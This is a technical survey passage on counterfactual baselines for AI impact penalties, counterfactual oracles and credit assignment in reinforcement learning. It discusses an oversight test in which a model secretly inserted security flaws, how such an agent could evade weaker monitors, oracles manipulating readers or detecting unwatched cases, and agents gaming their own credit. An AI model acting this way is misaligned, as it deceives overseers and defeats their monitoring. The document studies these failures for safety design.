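Researchers have so far mostly measured language-model agents' side effects in tests, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* observes. For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) continues the work that began with the gridworlds by testing whether agents will use fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention.

Recent proposals for penalties and constraints still compare an agent's action with doing nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of the world. Under Chen's interventional definition, an action has a side effect if performing it gives the outside world, such as databases, ledgers and sent emails, a different distribution of next states than doing nothing would, and if the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change.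 The agent's internal reasoning does not count as a side effect.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary rewards with the judgements of weaker AI models. Each overseer i gives an action a score qᵢ, and the penalty is how far the scores differ from those of a baseline action a₀:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty. After each action it raises λ if harm occurred and lowers it otherwise, aiming at a rate of harm α that the user has chosen. With η as the size of these adjustments, λ₀ as the initial weight and λ̄ as a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline, Overman and Bayati prove that

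average harm up to step t ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

A test of the method used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness, and the least thorough was the baseline. On average, half of the most thorough patches were written under a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The overseers were ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

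| Rule | Patches with an inserted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but at a target of 5%, it gave up about half of the problems that the most thorough patches solved. It did better on one of the text adventures in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average game reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without oversight.

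Vika describes the baseline as what happens by default, good or bad, and uses it to filter out harm that the agent didn't cause. Overman and Bayati instead use it as a safe fallback, and their proof assumes that it never causes harm. The games have no do-nothing option, so Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations as the baseline. In the software test, all four baselines they tried kept the rate of flawed patches within 1.1 percentage points of the target.

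If somebody can identify a safe fallback, using it avoids the winding-road problem. But in the software test, the agent under oversight also wrote the baseline patch. If it put the same flaw in all its patches, the overseers would probably score them alike and the penalty would be close to zero. The experiment ruled this out because only the most thorough patch came with the secret instruction. A developer who doesn't trust the agent would have to get the baseline patch from somewhere else.

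## Tying the counterfactual to a real chance event

A do-nothing baseline describes a run that nobody expected to happen, so the evaluator has to decide how it would have come about. A designer can remove much of that choice by giving the alternative a small, real chance of happening. The evaluator then asks what would have happened if one random event had turned out differently, which the laws of physics allow.

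### A start signal through a gas

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes starting an AI system with a signal that travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and not-X that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. As with other impact measures, the AI maximises its success at the task minus a weighted penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein cap the measure of success so that a huge success can't outweigh a huge penalty.

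The penalty compares the world given X with the world given not-X, using a coarse description made up of millions or billions of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the full list of values, then

penalty = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not-X)|

The gas can be very reliable, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is, as long as the condition's probability isn't zero. The designer has to leave out variables that directly measure the AI, such as its electricity use.

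Suppose the start signal of the clean-up agent passes through such a gas, and V is just the number of records lost:

| Records lost | Probability given X | Probability given not-X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.25. The back-up job runs half the time in both cases, so it adds nothing.

Lindner and colleagues took up this comparison of probabilities to deal with chaos. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, elects Alice instead of Bob. Nobody could have predicted this effect, so Alice's chance of winning is about the same given X and given not-X, and the penalty hardly changes.

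However, the formula works badly with many variables, because each new one divides the same probability among more combinations. Armstrong and Levinstein want many variables so that the AI can't gain power without disturbing some of them. But if V also includes ten fair coin tosses that have nothing to do with the server, the penalty falls from 0.25 to about 0.0002, although the agent destroys as many records as before. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would avoid the problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula. They also suggest measuring impact by how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to work out whether the AI had started. An AI that had reorganised the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough.

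### Why the three notions nearly agree

Armstrong and Levinstein add in a footnote that other kinds of counterfactual supposition might work better than conditional probability, especially for someone interested in what X causes rather than what it is evidence for. For a blocked signal, the choice between them makes little difference. G is 1 if the gas lets the signal through and 0 if it doesn't, so the clean-up agent's equation becomes A := Q × R × G. How many records would the server lose on average if the gas blocked the signal?

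- An intervention sets G to 0 and leaves the disk alone. The back-up job still runs half the time, so the average loss is 3.
- Backtracking looks for a different past that would have blocked the signal. Slightly different positions of some gas molecules are enough, and these affect nothing else on the server. The closeness rule has no reason to change the disk, so the average loss is again 3.
- The statistical-mechanical rule conditions on the blocked signal. This is no evidence about the disk, because the gas and the disk are independent, so the average loss is also 3.

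When the signal gets through, the average loss is 5.5. The average charge is therefore 2.5 in all three cases, which equals the 10 records a clean-up destroys times its probability of 1/4. To charge the agent for the particular day when the server lost 16 records, the evaluator also needs to know that the disk was nearly full. If the log shows this, all three methods give a loss of 6 and a charge of 10.

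The same methods gave charges of 10, 14 and 16 when the antecedent was that the agent did nothing, because the agent's inaction, unlike a blocked signal, depends on the disk. A blocked signal also has a positive probability even if the agent always cleans a full disk and the server logs both the disk and the seed bit. None of this requires the world to be indeterministic. Even if the exact positions of the molecules determine whether the signal gets through, nearly identical positions can lead to either result, and nobody has a record of the exact positions.

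The three notions give different charges if the event has a cause that also affects the loss in another way. Suppose half of all blocked signals are due to power cuts that also stop the back-up job. The average loss given a blocked signal is then 1.5, so conditioning gives a charge of 4, while an intervention on the signal still gives 2.5. Under backtracking, the charge depends on whether the closeness rule changes the molecules or the power supply.

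*Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) recommends random events as a general way to define counterfactuals for AI systems. The event could be a chaotic process, or a past result that someone has recorded but not yet revealed, as long as the AI can't manipulate it. The clean-up agent then can't lower its penalty by scheduling a deletion in advance, just as it can't when the comparison is with doing nothing from the start of the run.

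In the comments, Nate Soares objects that an agent that chose its actions this way would follow causal decision theory and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Armstrong replies that the method is for other events that could have gone differently, not for the agent's own decisions. A random start signal by itself therefore gives a penalty for running the agent, not for a single deletion. To penalize a single deletion, the designer would have to put a random gate in front of it.

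### Acting as if an unlikely event were certain

Armstrong has also proposed a way to make an agent act on a supposition that is almost certainly false, without giving it false beliefs. Choose an unlikely event E that the agent can't influence. The agent's utility is a constant C if E doesn't happen and an ordinary utility u if it does. If E has probability p, and u_E(a) is the average of u when E happens and the agent takes action a, then

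expected utility of a = (1 − p) × C + p × u_E(a)

The first term is the same for every action, and p only scales the second. The best action is therefore the one with the highest u_E(a), however small p is. An agent that was certain of E would choose the same action. For example, let p be one in a million and C be 5. If one action gives u = 10 when E happens and another gives u = 3, their expected utilities are 5.000005 and 4.999998, so a maximiser takes the first.

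The agent has no reason to avoid damage in worlds where E doesn't happen, and the actual world is almost certainly one of them. It would accept any harm in those worlds for the slightest gain in worlds where E happens. The derivation also fails if the agent can change p, because it then gains by making E more likely whenever it expects u to be higher than C.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar idea to get useful work out of low-impact systems. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at it. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. Each AI's utility depends only on worlds in which the other's start signal failed. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving a correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs therefore give the right coordinates, and since both are in fact running, the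 laser hits the asteroid.

### Oracles that answer as if nobody will read them

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world. If it forecasts that a company will fail, investors may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training for accuracy could therefore favour answers that are true only because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this incentive with a random erasure:

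1. The oracle gives a forecast o of a quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an erasure E occurs and nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the true value and gives the oracle a score, such as −(F − o)².
3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

This is the utility function above with C = 0. Only erased forecasts affect the reward, so the best forecast is the average of F given E. Nobody reads an erased forecast, so that average doesn't depend on o, and the oracle gains no reward by manipulating its readers.

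Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from the erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read.

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if no one read the forecast. The oracle forecasts 6, people read this, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that comes true after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training on published forecasts would favour 10.5, and publishing that number would push up the profit. The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but its forecast is wrong once people read it. That is acceptable for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points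 out, someone who asks about future risks wants a forecast that people can prevent from coming true.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a graph with two copies of the world, one actual and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* puts the erasures only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Operators then never have to discard a real answer, but there is also no real chance event. The counterfactual becomes an intervention on a model, with no erased cases to check it against.

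Real erasures limit what people can ask an oracle. It can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone still tests the treatment after an erasure.

### Counterfactual queries in the Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, a user can ask it how likely an event would be if its answer had no influence on the world, for instance because someone deleted the answer immediately. A second copy of the system then estimates whether revealing the answer would cause harm.

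Here the erasure is only a premise of the query. As under the statistical-mechanical rule, the answer is undefined if the premise has probability zero. If the premise contradicts the training data, any answer satisfies the training objective, and Bengio and colleagues worry that hidden goals could influence which one the system gives. They suggest rejecting queries whose premises are impossible or fall below a small probability threshold. Occasional real erasures would also help, because the premise would then sometimes be true.

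More recent versions of the design take account of the answer's influence instead of supposing it away. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, would ask during training how likely an event would be if the system were to answer q, for different values of q. They describe evaluating these counterfactuals accurately as an open problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat the published forecast as an intervention, which may change estimates about the future but not about the past. Separate software then looks for a forecast that stays correct after publication:

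q = P(event | do(published forecast = q))

Some questions have more than one forecast that would be correct once published. Suppose depositors empty a bank whenever a forecast puts its risk of failure above 50%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% could then both be correct. If a question has no such forecast, the software can choose the one that comes closest. Forecasts of this kind are more useful than a counterfactual oracle's to someone affected by their publication. But choosing between 10% and 90% means choosing what happens to the bank, and the designers want that choice to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

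### When people react to the rare event

If the gas blocks the start signal, the developers will probably try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. The world given not-X then usually contains a running AI. If the developers restart the clean-up agent 90% of the time, its penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.025, even though its behaviour is the same.

When a very reliable device fails, people may also conclude that something is badly wrong. Commenting on Armstrong's post, Paul Christiano considers a button that sets off explosives and works 99.9999% of the time. An AI that acts as if the explosives will never go off has to predict what people would do after the button failed, and Christiano expects they would panic and turn the AI off anyway.

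The post *humans get different counterfactuals* proposes a remedy in which the signal first passes through another stage that blocks it 1% of the time, and people can't tell whether that stage or the gas has failed. If the gas blocks one signal in a million, the first stage causes about 99.99% of failures. People will then treat a failure as an ordinary fault, and they can commit in advance not to restart the AI straight away. The AI still defines its counterfactual by the gas blocking the signal. But if people are willing to accept a 1% failure rate, the designer could define the counterfactual by that failure directly, and it is unclear what the gas adds.

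Oracles face a version of the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If people did this, the first oracle would forecast best by assuming that they read the second one's answer. Oracles that belong to different companies and have their answers erased at different times could influence each other in the same way.

### How rare the event should be

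Rare erasures waste few answers but provide little training data. With one erasure per million questions, an oracle that answers 1,000 questions a day gets one training example every 1,000 days. In the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter adds that the zero rewards for all the other questions could teach the oracle the wrong thing. Others reply that training can skip those questions, and developers can train the oracle on existing data first and use erasures to keep it up to date. Choosing the erased questions at random makes them representative of the questions whose answers people read.

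Very rare events cause trouble even without any training because, as Christiano points out, conditioning on them can make strange hypotheses likely. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a trillion, and the AI gives a probability of one in a billion that someone is secretly testing it and will block the signal. If the signal doesn't arrive, the secret test is 1,000 times as likely as the gas to be the reason. The penalty would then mostly compare the actual world with worlds where someone is secretly testing the AI.

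A chance of around 1% therefore seems better than one in a million. The oracle would gain about ten training examples and lose about ten answers a day, and nobody would need a strange hypothesis to explain an erasure.

### Keeping the event out of the agent's sight and reach

If software generates the erasures from a seed, an oracle that can read the seed can predict them. It could then answer accurately only when nobody will read the answer, and training would not discourage harmful answers the rest of the time. A physical source of noise, sampled after the oracle has answered, is safer.

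The oracle must also be unable to cause or prevent erasures. With the score −(F − o)², an erasure can only lower its reward, so it would gain by preventing them. Adding a large constant to the score would give it a reason to cause them. The automatic scorer also needs protection. One participant in the discussion of oracles doubts that anyone could secure it against a superintelligent system.

An agent that learns the event's outcome can behave unpredictably. Suppose Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Alice's utility still depends only on worlds in which Bob is off, so if Bob seems to be moving, Alice has to act on some far-fetched explanation. Armstrong and Levinstein expect both robots' behaviour to become undefined.

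The post *which counterfactuals should an ai follow* describes the same difficulty with a juror. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. If the juror supposes that the accused wasn't there but still remembers both remarks, the best explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the accused, which would suggest innocence. Interventions and conditioning both lead to this result because both keep the juror's observations. The post suggests either changing some observations too, so that the journalist never spoke, or reasoning like someone who knows less about the case. But someone has to decide which observations to change, much as with the closeness rule in backtracking, and it is easier to make sure that Alice can't see Bob.

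## Crediting actions and agents for a reward

During training, most learning agents choose their actions partly at random, so they have a real chance of acting differently after the same observations. The designer therefore doesn't need an unreliable start signal to supply the chance event. Reinforcement learning uses this randomness to work out which actions led to a high reward. The algorithm subtracts a number from the reward and makes the action more or less likely depending on the result. Researchers also call this number a baseline, although it is an amount of reward rather than a state of the world.

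### Baselines that cancel out

Let x be everything the agent has observed so far, and let G be the return, the total reward that follows. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a | x), which depends on adjustable parameters. Write Q(x, a) for the average return after action a. A policy gradient method changes the parameters step by step in the direction that raises the average return fastest. For a single decision, with the rest of the policy held fixed, that direction is

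Σₐ ∇π(a | x) Q(x, a)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each parameter. The algorithm doesn't know Q, but it can estimate the sum from experience. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the sum equals the average of ∇log π(a | x) × G over the actions the agent actually takes. So the algorithm runs the agent and makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

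If all returns are large and positive, this strengthens every action the agent takes, and the better ones pull ahead only slowly. Algorithms therefore use G − b instead of G. In the usual version, which Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) describe in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, b is the average return that the agent could expect before it acted. As long as b doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged:

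1. The baseline changes the average update by −Σₐ π(a | x) ∇log π(a | x) b.
2. Since π ∇log π = ∇π and b is the same for every action, this equals −b Σₐ ∇π(a | x).
3. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to 0 and the change is 0.

The choice of baseline can reduce or increase the noise in the updates, but it doesn't change their average direction. The wrong baseline therefore does less harm in credit assignment than in an impact penalty, where it can teach an agent to interfere, for example by taking a customer's sushi. The proof assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption because the predictor responds directly to the agent's policy.

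Suppose the clean-up agent's reward is minus the number of records lost, the disk is nearly full, and the agent cleans up half the time:

| Baseline | Value | Credit for cleaning up | Credit for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −16 | −6 |
| Return after doing nothing | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| The policy's average return | −11 | −5 | +5 |

Cleaning up gets 10 less than doing nothing in every row. Only this difference affects the average update, because making one of the two actions more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount.

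The difference is 10 because x includes the state of the disk. If the algorithm ignored the disk, the difference would be 14, as under Loewer's rule without a log. Once x includes the disk, only the seed bit can vary, so overriding the action, flipping the bit and conditioning on inaction all give 10. If the policy had no randomness, the algorithm would have nothing to compare, which is one reason developers make agents explore.

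### When the baseline depends on the action

If the baseline b varies with the action, it no longer factors out of the sum in step 2. The average update becomes Σₐ ∇π(a | x) (Q(x, a) − b(x, a)), so training favours actions with low baselines as well as those with high returns.

In the earlier example of the scheduled deletion, suppose the evaluator overrides only the clean-up. A clean-up on its own then gets a credit of −10, but one with the deletion scheduled beforehand gets 0, so training teaches the agent to schedule the deletion.

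A baseline can also depend so closely on the action that it predicts the whole return. Every action then gets zero credit, and the agent learns nothing.

### Overriding one agent's action

Credit methods differ in what they subtract. Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, sorts 69 papers by technique and by the size of the unit that receives credit, from a single token (a word or part of a word) to a whole agent. This section instead separates methods that override an action from methods that condition on what happened, a grouping that comes from neither Zhang nor the methods' inventors.

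David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's difference rewards belong to the first group. When several agents share a reward G, each agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the agent's action, a₋ᵢ are everyone else's actions, and cᵢ is a fixed default. If the agent can't influence the others, the second term doesn't depend on aᵢ. Anything the agent does to raise its own reward then raises the team's reward by the same amount, as with the Clarke payment in auctions.

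But when other agents respond to what agent i does, the formula doesn't specify how to treat their responses. An evaluator could replace agent i's action in the record and leave the rest unchanged, even if the environment could never have produced the resulting history. Or it could replace the action and rerun everything that came later. Suppose the clean-up triggers the back-up job (B := A). Editing the record keeps the back-up job and gives a charge of 10, whereas rerunning removes the job and gives 16.

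Editing the record also lets an agent inflate its own credit. Suppose two agents each have a copy of a file that is worth 10 to their team. The first tells the second to delete its copy, and it does. The team still has the first agent's copy, so its reward is unchanged. If the evaluator removes the first agent's message and copy from the record but keeps the deletion, no copy remains, and the first agent's credit rises from 0 to 10. In a rerun without the first agent, the second never receives the message and keeps its copy, so the first agent's credit stays at 0.

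COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the fixed default with an average over everything the agent might have done at that step:

Aᵢ = Q(x, a) − Σ_{a′} πᵢ(a′ | xᵢ) Q(x, (a′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum keeps the other agents' simultaneous actions fixed, which is reasonable because no agent can respond to an action within the same step. A critic, a model trained to predict returns, supplies the values of Q, which include the effects of later responses. The sum doesn't depend on the action agent i took, so the proof above applies.

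For a single agent, COMA's credit is the one in the last row of the table, and it depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent cleans up a nearly full disk 99% of the time, its average return is −15.9 and the credit for another clean-up is only −0.1, although the clean-up still destroys 10 records. This credit is suitable for adjusting a policy, but it would badly mislead an investigator who wanted to know how much damage the agent did.

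### Skill, luck and hindsight

The methods in the second group use information that arrives after the action. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is learning football and plays badly, but whose team wins because her partner Megan is very good. An ordinary algorithm strengthens everything Alice did. Her baseline can't correct for this, because nobody knew before the game how good Megan was.

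To put numbers on the example, suppose Alice plays well or badly with equal probability, and Megan is equally likely to be strong or weak. Playing well adds 1 goal and a strong partner adds 4. The last three columns show Alice's credit with three different baselines:

| Alice | Megan | Goals | Average of all games (2.5) | Average given Megan's strength | Average given the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
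| Well | Strong | 5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Badly | Strong | 4 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Well | Weak | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Badly | Weak | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, credit is right on average, at 0.5 for playing well and −0.5 for playing badly, but it has the wrong sign in half of the games. Taking Megan's strength into account removes all of this noise, but taking the final score into account makes every credit zero, because the score reveals how Alice played.

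Mesnard and colleagues turn this into a rule. If any information Φ from the rest of the run is independent of the action, given x, then the average return given x and Φ is a valid baseline. They prove that using this baseline leaves the average update unchanged and that the credit is no noisier than with the ordinary baseline.

The rule also prevents agents from manipulating their baselines. Suppose the evaluator measures Megan's strength after the game, and Alice could have injured her during it. An injury would lower both the team's score and the baseline by 4 goals, so it wouldn't reduce Alice's credit. The rule forbids this baseline because Megan's measured strength depends on what Alice did.

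Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, allows Φ to carry information about the action and corrects for it. In Mesnard and colleagues' general form of the method, the credit is

G − [π(a | x) / P(a | x, Φ)] × V(x, Φ)

where V(x, Φ) is the average return given x and Φ, and P(a | x, Φ) is how likely the action looks in hindsight. The correction works only if Φ doesn't rule out any action that the policy might have taken. Alice's final score does rule one out. Applied to her games anyway, the formula gives playing well an average credit of 1.5 and playing badly 1.0, a difference of 0.5 when the true difference is 1. Even where the correction is valid, the ratio can add noise.

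Counterfactual credit assignment, Mesnard and colleagues' own method, learns which hindsight information to use. One neural network summarises the whole run as Φ, and another predicts the agent's action from x and Φ. The first network is trained to predict the return, with a penalty if Φ helps the second network predict the action.

In one test, the agent had to match a number it saw, but random noise distorted its reward. More noise severely hurt an ordinary policy gradient but hardly affected the new method. With very little noise, the new method did somewhat worse because Φ still contained some information about the action, so the algorithm attributed part of the agent's success to luck. When the researchers weakened the penalty for containing this information, performance dropped sharply.

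In another test, an agent had to pick up a key, collect apples in a second room and then open a door for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10, depending on the episode, so the apple rewards obscured the reward for the door. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment reached that rate much sooner and also outperformed two versions of hindsight credit assignment.

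Mesnard and colleagues prove that the method can give the same answer as an intervention, even though it only conditions on information. If Φ is independent of the action given x, and the causal graph shows every independence in the data, then the average return given x, a and Φ equals the average return if someone had set the action to a in a run where Φ was observed. This theorem gives the method a foundation in structural causal models, but only to the extent that Φ captures the relevant luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) nevertheless counts the method among those that lack such a foundation, along with COCOA, a later hindsight method by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues.

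### The same luck under a different action

Asking how Alice would have done with the same partner is straightforward, because Megan exists whatever Alice does. It is harder to say what it means for a coin toss or a sampled word to have the same luck after a different action. Suppose an agent wins half the time whether it chooses left or right, and a hidden bit U is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two models fit these facts:

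- The agent wins if U = 1, whatever it chooses.
- The agent wins if U = 1 and it chooses left, or if U = 0 and it chooses right.

The agent chose left and won. This choice deserves no credit under the first model, where choosing right would also have won, but full credit under the second, where choosing right would have lost. Both models give the same probabilities under every intervention, so an experiment can tell them apart only by trying both actions with the same value of U.

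The answer can also be a probability. Suppose an agent's action had a 50% chance of success and failed, and another action would have had an 80% chance. If luck is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and each action succeeds when the number is below its chance of success, the failure means the number was above 0.5. The other action would have succeeded if the number was below 0.8, so its chance of success in this run was 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If each action has its own independent luck, the chance was 80%. If the actions share one number but the second succeeds when it is above 0.2, the chance was 100%.

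The Gumbel-max model is one way of choosing. A language model gives every possible next token v a score ℓ(v) and picks one at random, favouring high scores. An equivalent procedure adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total:

token = the v with the largest ℓ(v) + ξ(v), where ξ(v) = −log(−log u(v))

Each u(v) is an independent random number between 0 and 1. We can imagine a different earlier action with the same luck by keeping all the ξ(v) and recomputing the scores. If the actual token's score rises by at least as much as another token's, that other token can't overtake it. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives 60% in the examples above, in agreement with the first model of the hidden bit. The sampled outputs alone would fit the alternatives equally well.

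For training, the choice of model affects only noise. Choosing left always gets zero credit in the first model of the hidden bit, while in the second it gets +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, which also averages zero. Zhang makes the same point about reruns, where sharing random numbers or drawing new ones changes how much the results vary but not the average they estimate. An investigator can't rely on an average, because the question is about a single run. If that run took place on a computer, though, the code determines how the program uses its random numbers, and the investigator can rerun it with the same ones.

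### Removing a member of a team

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models, compares the final scores of several attempts at one task and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. This is very coarse for agents. In a software-engineering set-up Zhang mentions, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so after one wrong command early on, GRPO can penalise dozens of good ones equally.

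*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (CCPO; Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides credit between two agents that solve mathematical problems. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Solver also answers the problem without seeing the reasoning. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone.

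CCPO raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models trained with GRPO, compared with giving both agents the team's score. Other results were mixed, and one model's accuracy on the AMC23 benchmark fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the method it was compared with, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

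The Thinker can't affect the solo answer within a run, so that answer is a valid baseline. The proof covers the simple difference between the two scores. CCPO then rescales the difference with running averages that include the current batch, so the condition holds only approximately in practice.

The Solver is in a different position, because training changes how well it works alone. Its reward combines the team's score with its solo score, and the team's score counts for more when the Thinker has been helpful in the past. If the Solver gets worse at working alone, the Thinker looks more helpful, the solo score counts for less, and the pressure on the Solver to improve weakens. Li, Tian and colleagues don't report that this happened. They removed the Thinker after training and found that accuracy fell, for example from 61.0% to 56.4% for the smallest model, but accuracy would also fall if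 the Solver had merely become dependent on the Thinker.

### Rerunning the team from one message

Removing an agent also gives its teammates input they would never normally see. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting shift at 150 decision points in a team of three agents. At the 52 points where the agent's message mattered most, removing it changed the estimated reward by an average of 0.20 in one direction or the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The increases and decreases mostly cancelled out, leaving a mean change of +0.02. More reruns can't remove this shift. It is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it works like an action-independent baseline and doesn't misdirect training, but it does distort comparisons between agents.

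Their alternative, C3, replaces one message and reruns everything after it:

1. Restore the record of the run up to the message.
2. Sample several alternative messages from the agent's own policy.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task, several times for each alternative.
4. Credit each message with its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

If one message leads to a correct answer in 3 of 4 reruns and the only alternative in 1 of 4, their credits are +0.5 and −0.5. Each message's baseline excludes its own results, so good results don't raise it. In another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) found that C3 was the only one of 84 collected works to explicitly estimate counterfactual credit for single messages.

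Chen, Sun and colleagues checked the credits against a reference based on 16 new reruns of each message. With 4 reruns, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two such references. The ranking from a critic trained on the same data had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference.

They then trained a team of two with answers limited to 512 tokens. C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives the whole team one score and 69.3% for a method with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5%, but the untrained model already scored 88.5%, so part of the large gain under the tighter limit may come from learning to finish in time. Under the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the method with a critic, because it regenerates only what comes after the replaced message.

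Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. The researchers split the reruns for each opening message into two halves and compared the message rankings from each half. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 for a team of two, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the first message hardly affected the final answer.

Reruns are reliable only if the record contains everything that influences what happens next, or if the evaluator can redraw whatever is missing from the right probabilities. Zhang proves in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that a hidden variable can leave even the sign of the credit unknown. For example, suppose an agent restarts a service exactly when an unrecorded fault is present, which is half the time, and every run succeeds. If the restart repairs a fault that would otherwise make the run fail, and is harmless when there is no fault, restarting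 improves the outcome by 0.5 on average. If the fault is harmless but restarting without it would crash the service, restarting worsens the outcome by 0.5 on average. The records are the same in both cases. Restoring the full state and trying both actions would show which case holds, whereas no ordinary experiment could distinguish between the two models of the hidden bit.

### Twins with the same random numbers

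An agent that searches documents to answer questions is unusually well suited to reruns, because the search tool, the documents and the grader can all be deterministic. The only randomness is then in how the model samples its tokens. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, use the Gumbel-max model to hold that randomness fixed. They label every random number by its episode, turn, line and position in the line. To judge the decision at one turn, they replace it with another sample from the policy and use the original random numbers for all later turns. The decision's credit is the actual score minus the score of this "twin" episode.

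Sharing the random numbers between the two runs multiplies the variance of the credit by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. The correlation averaged 0.57, so sharing reduced the variance to 43% of what it was with new random numbers. The reduction is largest for decisions that matter little, because the twin run then usually repeats the original and the credit is exactly zero.

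The researchers estimated the true value of 1,036 decisions from 128 reruns each, and counted how often several methods gave credit with the wrong sign to decisions that made a noticeable difference:

| Method | Wrong sign |
|---|---|
| One credit for the whole episode (GRPO) | 31.8% |
| One rerun with new random numbers | 21.7% |
| Several reruns from before and after the decision | 18.6% |
| One rerun with the same random numbers | 6.9% |

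On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.4% after training with GRPO and 42.7% with twins. Twins with new random numbers reached 41.2%, so most of the improvement came from rerunning single decisions and the rest from using the same random numbers in the reruns.

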